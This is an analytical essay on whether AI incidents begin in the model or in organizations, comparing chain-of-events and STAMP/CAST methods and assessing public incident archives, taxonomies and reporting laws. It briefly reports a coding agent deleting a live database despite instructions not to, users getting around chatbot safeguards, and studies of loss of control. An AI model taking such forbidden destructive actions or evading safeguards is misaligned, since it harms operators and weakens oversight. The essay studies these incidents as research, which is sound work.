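*Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* describes a hospital trial in which a newly trained safety team used CAST to analyze one incident. The team identified unsafe actions by frontline staff, as well as unsafe decisions by departmental managers and the reasons for those decisions. It learned more than the conventional approach had revealed. The trial suggests that people who are not systems engineers can use CAST, but one incident cannot show how often the method would reveal more than the conventional approach.

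### Leveson's argument against chains of events

Leveson accepts that chain models are sometimes adequate. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, moisture gets into a metal tank, corrosion weakens it, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers can interrupt that sequence at several points, for instance by using a stronger tank or putting a barrier around it. But she argues that complex systems with software and people in them rarely behave like the tank.

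One difficulty is deciding where a chain begins. *Engineering a Safer World*, by Leveson, treats the choice of events and of the conditions linking them as subjective. A presentation by Leveson describes a ferry's capsizing as a series of events: someone overslept, a deckhand did not close the doors, the bosun did not check them, and a captain in a hurry left the dock. An investigator could just as well begin with the person who wrote a timetable with no slack, or with a designer who gave the captain no way to see whether the doors were shut. The choice matters because people tend to fix whatever comes first in the chain.

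Thomas (2015) calls the appeal of tracing an accident to a single starting point "root cause seduction". It creates an illusion of control, and organizations that give in to it keep correcting symptoms while the same accident happens again.

Chain models also leave out feedback. Leveson and Thomas point out that analyzing events one at a time works only if each event is independent of all but its immediate neighbors and no feedback loops connect them. The chain formula for the hospital holds only under the same independence.

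Design decisions fit badly into a chain of events because they are not events in the accident. At Moerdijk, engineers had configured the control system for normal operation, so it gave operators almost no help during a startup. An investigator could not list this lack of help as an event on the day of the explosion because it was a condition that had existed all along.

Gradual drift is even harder to place in a chain of events. Tests had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell plants, without an explosion. The catalyst did not become dangerous on any one day that the staff could have noticed, and each shipment probably looked much like the one before.

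### How much can a better chain represent?

A defender of chain models can accept most of this and draw a longer chain. The Swiss cheese model and HFACS already include organizational causes. A chain can also include a missing sensor as a condition and show a feedback loop as a sequence of events, such as short queues in January leading to a staffing cut in March, which leads to more missed patients in April. AcciMap, a method associated with the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, similarly charts an accident's causes on levels from government down to physical events, with arrows between them.

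The developers of the systems methods partly agree. Leveson and Thomas describe the chain of failure events as a subset of STAMP, and in the CAST chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, tracing the chain of events closest to the loss is an early step in the investigation. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA as a way to establish "possible causal chains" between bad outcomes and inadequate control.

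The charge of arbitrariness also applies to both chain and systems models. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, an early statement of the systems theory, Leveson called for a less subjective understanding of accidents. Yet the analyst decides where a system ends, and therefore which controllers can appear among the causes. If an investigator draws the boundary around the hospital, the analysis leaves out the regional authority that set its budget.

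I find the reply persuasive as a defense of chains in general.

A chain that can start in a budget meeting and loop back to it no longer supports the cascade model's claims that harm in AI incidents begins in the AI model and flows one way.

The remaining difference between a good chain and a control structure is practical. Missing feedback is easier to see in a control structure, because whoever draws it must consider what feedback every controller receives, while someone drawing a chain has to think of the gap unprompted. But STAMP's breadth also makes it hard to refute. Leveson and Thomas state that it omits no causes, so hardly any single incident could count against it. The cascade model is easier to refute because it predicts where incidents begin.

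### Applications to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the systems argument to AI. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's test performance. The paper argues that risk depends on the structure of the system around a model, including its incentives, staffing and lines of communication. Good scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness are necessary for responsible design, but they describe one component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe.

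One example is a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs could have missed the problem.

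Kroll and colleagues draw most of their lessons from older disasters, such as the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases make it plausible that organizations matter just as much in AI incidents, but they cannot show how often AI incidents begin with a model flaw.

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA and related methods to AI systems. Their studies analyze possible accidents and do not test whether STAMP explains real AI incidents better than a chain model does.

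The broadest of these studies, by Rismani and colleagues, covered three systems. The first was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. The second, in Canada, was a program that learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each dose. The third was a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the two medical systems, the researchers consulted the developers or their published work. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. They drew three control diagrams for each system.

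The four steps carried over to AI, with some changes. The researchers widened the list of losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis model, for example, is an advisory tool if doctors may ignore its warnings, but a controller if the hospital requires them to act on those warnings. Finally, the researchers added a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

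For the sepsis model, one hazard was that a doctor could misdiagnose a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect alert. An audit of the model alone could find its performance acceptable and miss this hazard. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every relationship as control and feedback captures little of how people collaborate or influence one another, and that the results depend on the analysts' own assumptions.

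In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI company's internal use of a language model and concluded that STPA can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

Two later studies concern loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP to show that the causes can include weak governance and poor feedback as well as properties of the AI. The study examines one simple control structure and does not compare STAMP with other approaches.

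In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. One of their methods was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to study how ordinary variation in everyday work can combine to cause an accident without any part failing. Their general finding was that published safety frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify who holds certain governance responsibilities or whether those people get the feedback they need. The companies may well have filled these gaps internally. Confirming that any of the hazards they identified exists in practice would require operating data that only the developers have.

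## What can incident records show about cause and order?

Companies rarely share their operating data, so researchers who want to test the cascade model have to rely mostly on public incident records. The test requires records that show what went wrong first and which harms led to others. But public archives serve other purposes, such as warning developers about past failures, and they show who was harmed much more clearly than they show the cause.

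### Four archives

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in news articles they happened to read, though some search for incidents or submit legal filings, academic articles and social media posts. Editors decide which submissions describe an incident and group the reports about each one. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked it, and by mid-November 2026 the newest entry on its front page was number 1828.

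AIAAIC in "AIAAIC Repository" stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Its curators also work by hand and accept public submissions, but they include a wider range of cases, such as controversies and incidents involving simpler algorithms.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is almost entirely automated. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model then writes each entry's summary and labels from three of its articles. By mid-November 2026, the monitor listed about 19,000 entries, over ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, but many are hazards in which nobody has come to harm, such as India's decision to fund a group of AI-enabled intelligence satellites.

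The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the reports in the AI Incident Database (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It collects no incidents of its own. In March 2026 it covered 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026).

| Archive | Who selects and labels | Fields that bear on cause |
|---|---|---|
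| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit and editors select | Several optional taxonomies, none of which covers every incident |
| AIAAIC | Curators, with submissions from the public | Labels for risk, system and governance |
| OECD monitor | Language models | None specifically; labels cover harm, industry, people affected, and the system's task and autonomy |
| MIT tracker | A language model | Whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether it was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment |

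The labels often omit information that is in the text. One OECD entry from November 2026 concerns facial recognition in British policing. Its summary describes poor images, a lack of oversight, and officers who treated possible matches as conclusive. Its labels list the task as recognition, the harm as a violation of rights, and the principles at stake as "fairness" and "accountability", so a count of these labels would not show what the officers did.

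The MIT tracker's labels come closer to cause, but "human" is too broad to separate individual causes from organizational ones. It could mean an officer who trusted a bad match or the senior managers who never required a second check.

### Asking for a technical cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy attempts to record causes in more detail. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for the usual situation, in which outsiders do not know exactly what went wrong. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, because news reports nearly always mention it. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer how developers probably built the system. The annotator uses all of this to infer likely technical failures, such as "distributional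 bias" or "concept drift".

Each label is marked "known" or "potential" and includes the passage that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were marked "potential". The average incident received 3.78 technical failure causes.

This is a sensible use of thin evidence for engineers who want to know what might go wrong with a similar system, but it cannot test whether incidents begin in the AI model. Suppose an annotator reads about the hospital whose triage model gave a low score to a patient with a heart attack. From similar incidents and some expertise, the annotator might infer that the training data contained too few patients with those symptoms, and could well be right. But the taxonomy has no label for a night shift with only one nurse, so the record would list several technical causes and omit the organizational one. That record would then help guide the next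 annotator, so a wrong guess could spread to other records.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, acknowledges that the archive includes deepfakes and other incidents in which the AI had no technical failing. It says that nobody needs to apply the taxonomy to those incidents. But then the labeled incidents are the ones in which somebody already expected a technical failure, so nearly all of them will have one. By 2024, annotators had labeled 188 of more than 750 incidents. Pittaras and McGregor had designed the taxonomy from the perspective of machine learning engineers, and they planned to add other perspectives because incidents typically have several kinds of cause.

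### Which account the gaps favor

Before an incident reaches an archive, somebody has to detect the harm and recognize that AI played a part. A record has to survive and reach someone who will report it, and the archive has to find the report and judge it relevant. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at these stages multiply. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user is likely to reach an archive, but a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably is not. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise warn that the archives overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

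News selection favors the cascade model's claim about origins, because a glaring wrong output is the easiest sign to spot that AI was involved. A failure at an understaffed office with adequate software seldom looks like an AI story. Misuse is an important exception. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) classed 27 of them as scams and impersonation and 25 as political influence operations. In most of these cases, the AI did what its users wanted.

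The effect on the claim about spread is the opposite. News coverage favors sudden harm to identifiable people and tends to miss slow damage to a market or a public service, so the archives probably understate how often harm reaches institutions. This bias may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting may be growing as AI becomes routine and individual failures attract less coverage.

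Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. After Atherton noticed fake election videos from Kosovo, he searched for earlier incidents there that the international press had overlooked. As a result, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents in that batch. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The entries also do not represent equal amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some entries described a single person and others described a pattern across many users. A cause's share of entries can therefore differ greatly from its share of harm.

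Defining an incident as sudden makes a chain look more natural, because a sudden event has an obvious starting point. AIAAIC's definition begins with "a sudden known or unknown event", as Sidhu and colleagues report. A record of sudden events at Shell's Moerdijk plant would start with the explosion and miss the slow change in the catalyst. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, acknowledges a similar gap. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops slowly and rarely produces an event anyone would report.

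Even a famous incident can lack clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Without those dates, nobody can establish whether the algorithm or the practices around it came first.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. Lawsuits and official inquiries take months or years, so a finding that managers ignored warnings, or any later damage to a court or a market, may end up in a different entry from the accident. This hides both the organizational causes that a systems analysis looks for and the spread that the cascade model predicts.

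Recording one cause per incident biases the record against the systems account in almost every case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns each incident one primary failure mode, and cautions that this identifies the failure closest to the harm. If a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, the closest failure is usually the output, so the incident appears to begin in the model. If a police officer arrests the wrong person after a faulty match, the closest failure may be the officer's decision, which counts against the cascade model. Both records leave out earlier decisions about design, purchasing and supervision. A record with one cause also contains no sequence, so it cannot show that one harm led to another.

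**Missing internal documents** bias the record in the same direction as news selection. The public can often see what an AI system did, but not the staffing plan or the test results that managers read before they approved it. Some records contain no explanation. On November 9, 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The city's notice, which the AI Incident Database links to, listed the cause as unknown and under investigation. An analyst who had to choose a cause from that notice would probably blame the driving system, because it is the only part of the operation the notice describes in action.

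**Flaws that cause no harm** rarely enter the archives, which makes almost any suspected cause look more dangerous than it is. In the example of the hospital with quiet and busy shifts, 1,500 wrong scores in every million get past both the users and the hospital's checks. If an archive contained all 1,500, every entry would include a wrong score, which would look like strong support for the cascade model, but every entry would also include a failed check.

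Busy shifts produced 1,440 of the 1,500 errors, or 96 percent. The archive would show this only if somebody had recorded the staffing each time. Even then, the 96 percent would mean little unless readers also knew that busy shifts produced just 20 percent of the scores, and calculating that share requires data from all the shifts on which nothing went wrong. The systems account has the same weakness, because many hospitals are short of staff every night without a disaster.

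Public records can still refute the claim that all incidents begin in the AI model, since one well-documented incident that began in an organization is enough. Mengesha and colleagues also use the archives to set a lower bound on harm, because the true amount can hardly be less than the amount reported. But the proportion of entries that list a model as the cause is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of incidents that began in one.

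### Can people and models agree on the labels?

Researchers also need to know whether different coders would label the same incident the same way before trusting any such proportion. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of this, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each labeled ten incidents independently, using five taxonomies and only the reports in the AI Incident Database. The reviewers then settled their disagreements, and the tracker's team compared the agreed labels with those of eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI.

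The reviewers themselves often disagreed. For ratings with a natural order, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm, conventionally considered "fair" agreement, and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, considered "moderate".

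The language models did comparatively well on most of the taxonomies, but on risk level, four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' final labels less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five taxonomies. It also gave the same label in 94 percent of repeated runs, compared with 69 percent for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

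All eight models comfortably beat the human baseline on the causal taxonomy, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the team measured agreement by the percentage of exact matches, which does not correct for chance. If nearly every incident in an archive happened after deployment, two coders could agree on timing almost every time without reading closely.

The sample also has only ten incidents, so where each incident has a single label, changing one label moves the result by ten percentage points. The team developed the clearer instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, and it plans a larger study with separate incidents held back for checking. The pilot makes automated labeling look promising but does not establish its accuracy. In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that the tracker's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20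 percent of incidents.

Even if the reviewers and the models agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong about the cause, because they rely on the same press reports. A newspaper might, for example, have blamed the algorithm without asking about staffing.

### What a useful record would contain

Testing the cascade model takes different evidence for each of its claims.

| Claim | Evidence a record would need |
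|---|---|
| The incident begins in the AI model | The output, the error rate the vendor had stated, and dated decisions about purchasing, staffing and checks |
| Harm moves from level to level in order | A date for each harm |
| Each harm causes the next | Comparable cases in which the earlier harm did not occur |
| Nothing flows back to earlier levels | Changes to the system, staffing or rules after each harm |

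Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organizations preserve technical and organizational records together. Technical records include logs of what users and AI agents did, and any changes to the system's permissions. Organizational records cover safeguards, oversight, approvals, and design changes after deployment. For the hospital, the logs would include the time of each score and each override. They would show that a nurse clicked "accept" but not why the nurse was working alone, so the hospital would also need to keep the night's staffing records, the vendor's warning about low scores, and the minutes of the meeting that abolished the second assessment.

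Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Detailed logs may also expose private conversations.

Paeth and colleagues argue that some facts will remain unavailable even if the law requires reports. A company may never have logged the relevant output, or someone may have destroyed the log. No document can show on its own whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Aviation records have gaps too, despite the field's long tradition of investigation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites industry figures showing that 43 percent of the commercial accidents that experts had classified for 2018–2023 had no published final report.

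The most ambitious new source is *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalog of incidents involving AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Each includes a quotation from a supporting source and separate fields for how the event began, how independently the agent acted, what safeguards existed, and whether anyone was harmed.

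The registry also labels causal role. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. In the other two, someone had only prompted a response. These labels improve on "human or AI" because they distinguish an agent that does damage from a person who follows bad advice, but they still identify only who took the consequential step. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to touch it. The label "agent acted" is correct, but it doesn't explain why the agent was able to delete the database.

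The registry has fields that might help answer that question, but public sources rarely contain the information needed to fill them in. Whether safeguards worked is unknown in 390 of the 487 records, and the extent of the agent's access to tools is unknown in every record. A better form wouldn't fill these gaps, because the necessary documents haven't been published.

Unusually, the registry includes many flaws that had caused no harm. Of its 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, only five involved actual harm. These records partly fill a gap in the older archives, but they don't show how often a flaw leads to harm, because the mix depends on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the original labels, so the registry has no measure of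 independent agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could supply information that journalists cannot. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days otherwise. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office instead. These reports may lead to investigations, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

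The wording of the forms could also bias the evidence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", then requests the likely cause and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. A hospital whose triage model performed exactly as the vendor had promised would struggle to answer the first question, and its easiest answer would be to call the low score a malfunction.

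American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition of an incident and sets a 72-hour deadline. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027.

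California's definition covers harm from tampering with a model or stealing it, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and certain kinds of deception by a model. It would ordinarily exclude a wrongful arrest or a missed heart attack. Reports collected under it would therefore mostly describe incidents centered on the model. Researchers may not see the reports anyway, since neither California nor New York requires public disclosure.

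The OECD's plans are more promising for research. It is developing a public submission process based on its common reporting framework, which covers whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor and has categories for overreliance, misuse and human error. It also intends to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Courts can compel a company to hand over purchasing records and internal emails that reporters usually can't get, but only when someone can afford to bring a case.

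## Where do recorded AI incidents begin?

Several research teams have sorted incidents from the public archives by what went wrong. If the cascade model were right about where incidents begin, most of them would involve a flaw in an AI model. In four studies, model failures account for only 12 to 45 percent of incidents. The range is wide because the studies used different incidents and different definitions of model failure. A fifth study seems to contradict the others, placing 58 percent of incidents at the capability layer, which concerns what the AI system itself does.

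### People who misuse working systems

The clearest evidence against the origin claim comes from generative AI. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analyzed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They excluded the OECD's monitor because it selects its entries automatically. For each incident, they recorded all the technical or user failures that contributed most directly to the harm. Two researchers practiced together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and resolved each disagreement through discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before these discussions.

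| Stage of the failure | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination, or stating falsehoods as fact (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25) |
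| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6), unclear information about the system's limits (3) |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one incident could involve failures at several stages.

Much of the malicious use involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. For example, fraudsters imitated executives to steal from companies, and other people spread false stories about politicians. In such cases the AI usually did what its user wanted, so the harm did not start with a flaw in the model.

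Even most of the design failures were not faults in a model. In 86 of them, the problem was how developers had collected and used data, often by copying it from the internet without consent, and a model trained on such data can still work well. At most 143 incidents, or 29 percent, involved a flaw in the model itself, counting the development failures and the incidents with poor training data.

These proportions probably don't apply to AI in general. Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious. A driver-assistance system, for example, is much less useful to a malicious user than a voice generator. Even within generative AI, the pattern depends on what the system produces. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, audio and video, while hallucination was a frequent failure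 in systems that write text.

### Organizations that deploy systems badly

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* attributes most incidents involving children to failures in how people and organizations deployed and governed AI. These failures account for 779 of its 1,331 incidents (59 percent), compared with 297 (22 percent) for misuse, 196 (15 percent) for the model and 59 (4 percent) for the handling of private data. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor that Li and colleagues had excluded.

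The team assigned each incident only one failure mode, the one closest to the harm. Two members coded the incidents independently and then settled their differences. On a random sample of 150, their agreement on failure modes before discussion was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and the team describes its findings on failure modes as provisional.

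The four totals may be more reliable than that score suggests. The coders had the most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one broad group, so confusing the two would not change the totals. But the team did not publish a separate agreement score for the broad groups.

I am more doubtful about the boundaries between the groups. "Violation of contextual norms" is the largest failure mode, with 398 incidents, and the researchers count it as a deployment failure. For example, My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023, discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers blame Snap's decision to deploy it in an app that many minors use. Someone else could reasonably blame the model for what it said. Li and colleagues do classify a similarly named failure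 under development, although they apply it to systems that disappoint their users, for instance by producing gibberish. If all 398 incidents counted as model failures, the model's share would rise from 15 to 45 percent.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also found organizational causes most often. It analyzed 202 incidents that AIAAIC had recorded for 2023 and 2024, nearly all labeled as privacy or ethical issues. Two researchers coded the reports independently in weekly batches and resolved disagreements in meetings, again without giving an agreement score. They could assign several causes to one incident. They identified organizational causes in 117 incidents (58 percent), human causes in 69 (34 percent), and technical causes, meaning errors or bias in the AI, in 25 (12 percent). They attributed ten incidents to functions that developers had deliberately built in and eight to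 governments, and they found no stated cause in 15.

This result is partly due to how the researchers selected incidents. The most prominent organizational cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, as when a social media company trained a model on users' data without asking them. A search for privacy incidents will find many such cases. The sample also includes controversies in which nobody had yet been harmed, and the researchers identified concrete harm in only 90 of the 202 incidents. They also list public distrust of AI as a human cause. Their example, a campaign by more than 56,000 South Korean parents that delayed the introduction of AI textbooks, is hard to describe as an accident.

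So the 58 percent figure is weak evidence of how often organizations cause AI incidents in general, but individual cases are still informative. For example, a company that sells its users' conversations with a chatbot can violate their privacy even if every answer the chatbot gave was correct.

### Models that get things wrong

The best support for the origin claim comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann used more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database to identify six ways AI leads to harm.

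| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Forum users imitated celebrities' voices in hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker manipulates the system or gets around its safeguards | Users wrote prompts that made ChatGPT produce violent content |
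| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results | An Arkansas algorithm wrongly calculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | People supervising a system do not catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers of English tests accepted implausible accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system does unintended harm in the place where an organization uses it | Starbucks's scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours |

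Hoffmann then applied these categories to a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database, allowing more than one mechanism for each. AI failures appeared in 89 incidents (45 percent), and Hoffmann calls these failures "by far the dominant cause of harm". The study deserves particular weight because it is the only one of the four that randomly sampled incidents involving all kinds of AI. But it had a single author and gives no agreement score.

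The definition of AI failure is broad, covering any error, malfunction, loss of performance or biased output. Some of the 89 would not count as departures under a stricter rule that treats a model within its stated error rate as operating properly. Hoffmann could not apply that rule because public reports seldom mention a vendor's stated error rate.

In the English-test case, an AI failure combined with a failure of oversight. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had taken the test for someone else. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company could invalidate a result, yet it still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then canceled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann presents the case as a failure of oversight, but a coder who had to choose one cause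 could just as easily have blamed the software.

### How 58 percent and 15 percent can both be right

Allmendinger and colleagues place 1,107 of their 1,901 company-linked incidents (58 percent) at the capability layer, 472 (25 percent) at the human interaction layer and 315 (17 percent) at the systemic layer. The breakdown omits the other seven. Two language models coded the incidents, and their agreement on the layer was reasonably good, with a kappa between 0.73 and 0.80 over three runs. Careless labeling is therefore unlikely to explain why the capability layer's share is almost four times the 15 percent for incidents involving children.

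A larger part of the explanation is that Allmendinger and colleagues classify incidents by where the harm first arose, while the children's study classifies them by the failure closest to the harm. The incident in which an Amazon robot punctured a can of bear repellent would belong to the capability layer even if the robot had moved exactly as its designers intended and a manager had misplaced the can.

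Li and colleagues use the same three layer names as Allmendinger and colleagues, but to locate failures rather than harm. They place development failures largely at the capability layer and failures of use and release largely at the human interaction layer. On that basis, the capability layer accounts for roughly 24 percent of their incidents.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the question from the effect of the sample. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, the closest category to a model failure is "system failure", in which the AI makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack. The capability layer contains 730 of these, or 38 percent of all 1,901 incidents. The layer's other 377 incidents involve other types of risk.

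The sample also leaves out most misuse. It includes only incidents with a provider or deployer that reports to the securities regulator, and private individuals who use AI do not count as deployers. The archives list no responsible company for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. As a result, misuse makes up 8 percent of the sample, compared with 43 percent of the full collection of 9,001 incidents.

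We can estimate the figures for the full collection by assuming that no misuse incident belongs to the capability layer and that all other incidents resemble those in the sample.

| What we count | In the 1,901 sampled incidents | In all 9,001 incidents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| All harm that first arose at the capability layer | 58% | 36% |
| Only system failures at that layer | 38% | 24% |

The gap between 58 and 15 percent is about 43 percentage points. Changing the question accounts for 12 to 20 of them and changing the sample for 14 to 22, depending on which change we make first. The remaining nine or so points could come from differences in categories or from the kinds of incidents that involve children.

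The estimate of 24 percent is probably too high. Five companies account for 76 percent of the sampled incidents, so the sample would represent the rest of the archives poorly even if it included the missing misuse incidents. Risks that Allmendinger and colleagues classify under "AI system safety" make up 30 percent of the sample but only 13 percent of the full collection. Adding the missing misuse incidents would lower the 30 percent only to about 19 percent.

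Categories matter even though the remainder is small. Reclassifying violations of contextual norms would raise the children's figure by 30 points, more than either of the other two changes. The two studies can therefore both be accurate, but neither percentage measures how many incidents began in a model.

### The failure closest to the harm

None of these studies recorded which failure came first. The coders mostly looked for failures close to the harm.

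In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists this primarily as a model failure. But it describes the model's error as ordinary and attributes the severity to the procedure around it, which did not require anyone to confirm the alert before the armed response.

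The dataset would record this incident as a failure of the model whether the vendor had warned the school about false alarms or promised that they would not happen. If the vendor had warned the school, the procedure was inadequate from the day the school adopted it, and the incident would have begun in an organization before the detector flagged the chips. If the vendor had promised that there would be no false alarms, the first departure could well have been in the model.

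A purchasing decision can go unrecorded in the same way. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example bought the cheapest triage model available, knowing that the vendor had trained it mostly on younger patients. Months later, the model gives an 80-year-old a dangerously low score. The score is the failure closest to the harm, but the hospital's mistake in buying the model led to it.

This kind of coding may also explain why weak oversight appears so rare among incidents involving children. Violations of contextual norms, breaches of rules, and overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design account for 771 of the 779 deployment failures. All other causes in the group, including inadequate oversight, account for the remaining eight. I doubt that poor supervision contributed to so few of the 1,331 incidents. More likely, something else usually happened between the lack of supervision and the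 harm, as it did in Baltimore.

Coders can also make the opposite error and miss a weak safeguard by labeling an incident as misuse. When criminals persuade a chatbot to write malicious software, their intention is obvious, so "malicious use" is the natural label. But if the developer had built a safeguard to refuse such requests, the safeguard failed too. Li and colleagues recorded 198 cases of malicious use but only 13 failures of safety guardrails. Reports often do not identify the tool, so coders may have had no way to check its safeguards. Hoffmann had the same difficulty with 48 of the 200 incidents in the random sample and could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or used one designed for harm.

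Allowing several causes per incident solves only part of the problem. Li and colleagues report totals for four stages that add up to 540 across 499 incidents. If every incident received at least one code, at most 41 (8 percent) involved failures at more than one stage. Their rule was also to look for technical or user failures, and none of their 14 failure modes covers staffing or supervision at the organization that deploys the AI. Hoffmann considers a "chain of harm" that begins when an organization deploys the system, so the chain excludes the decision to buy it.

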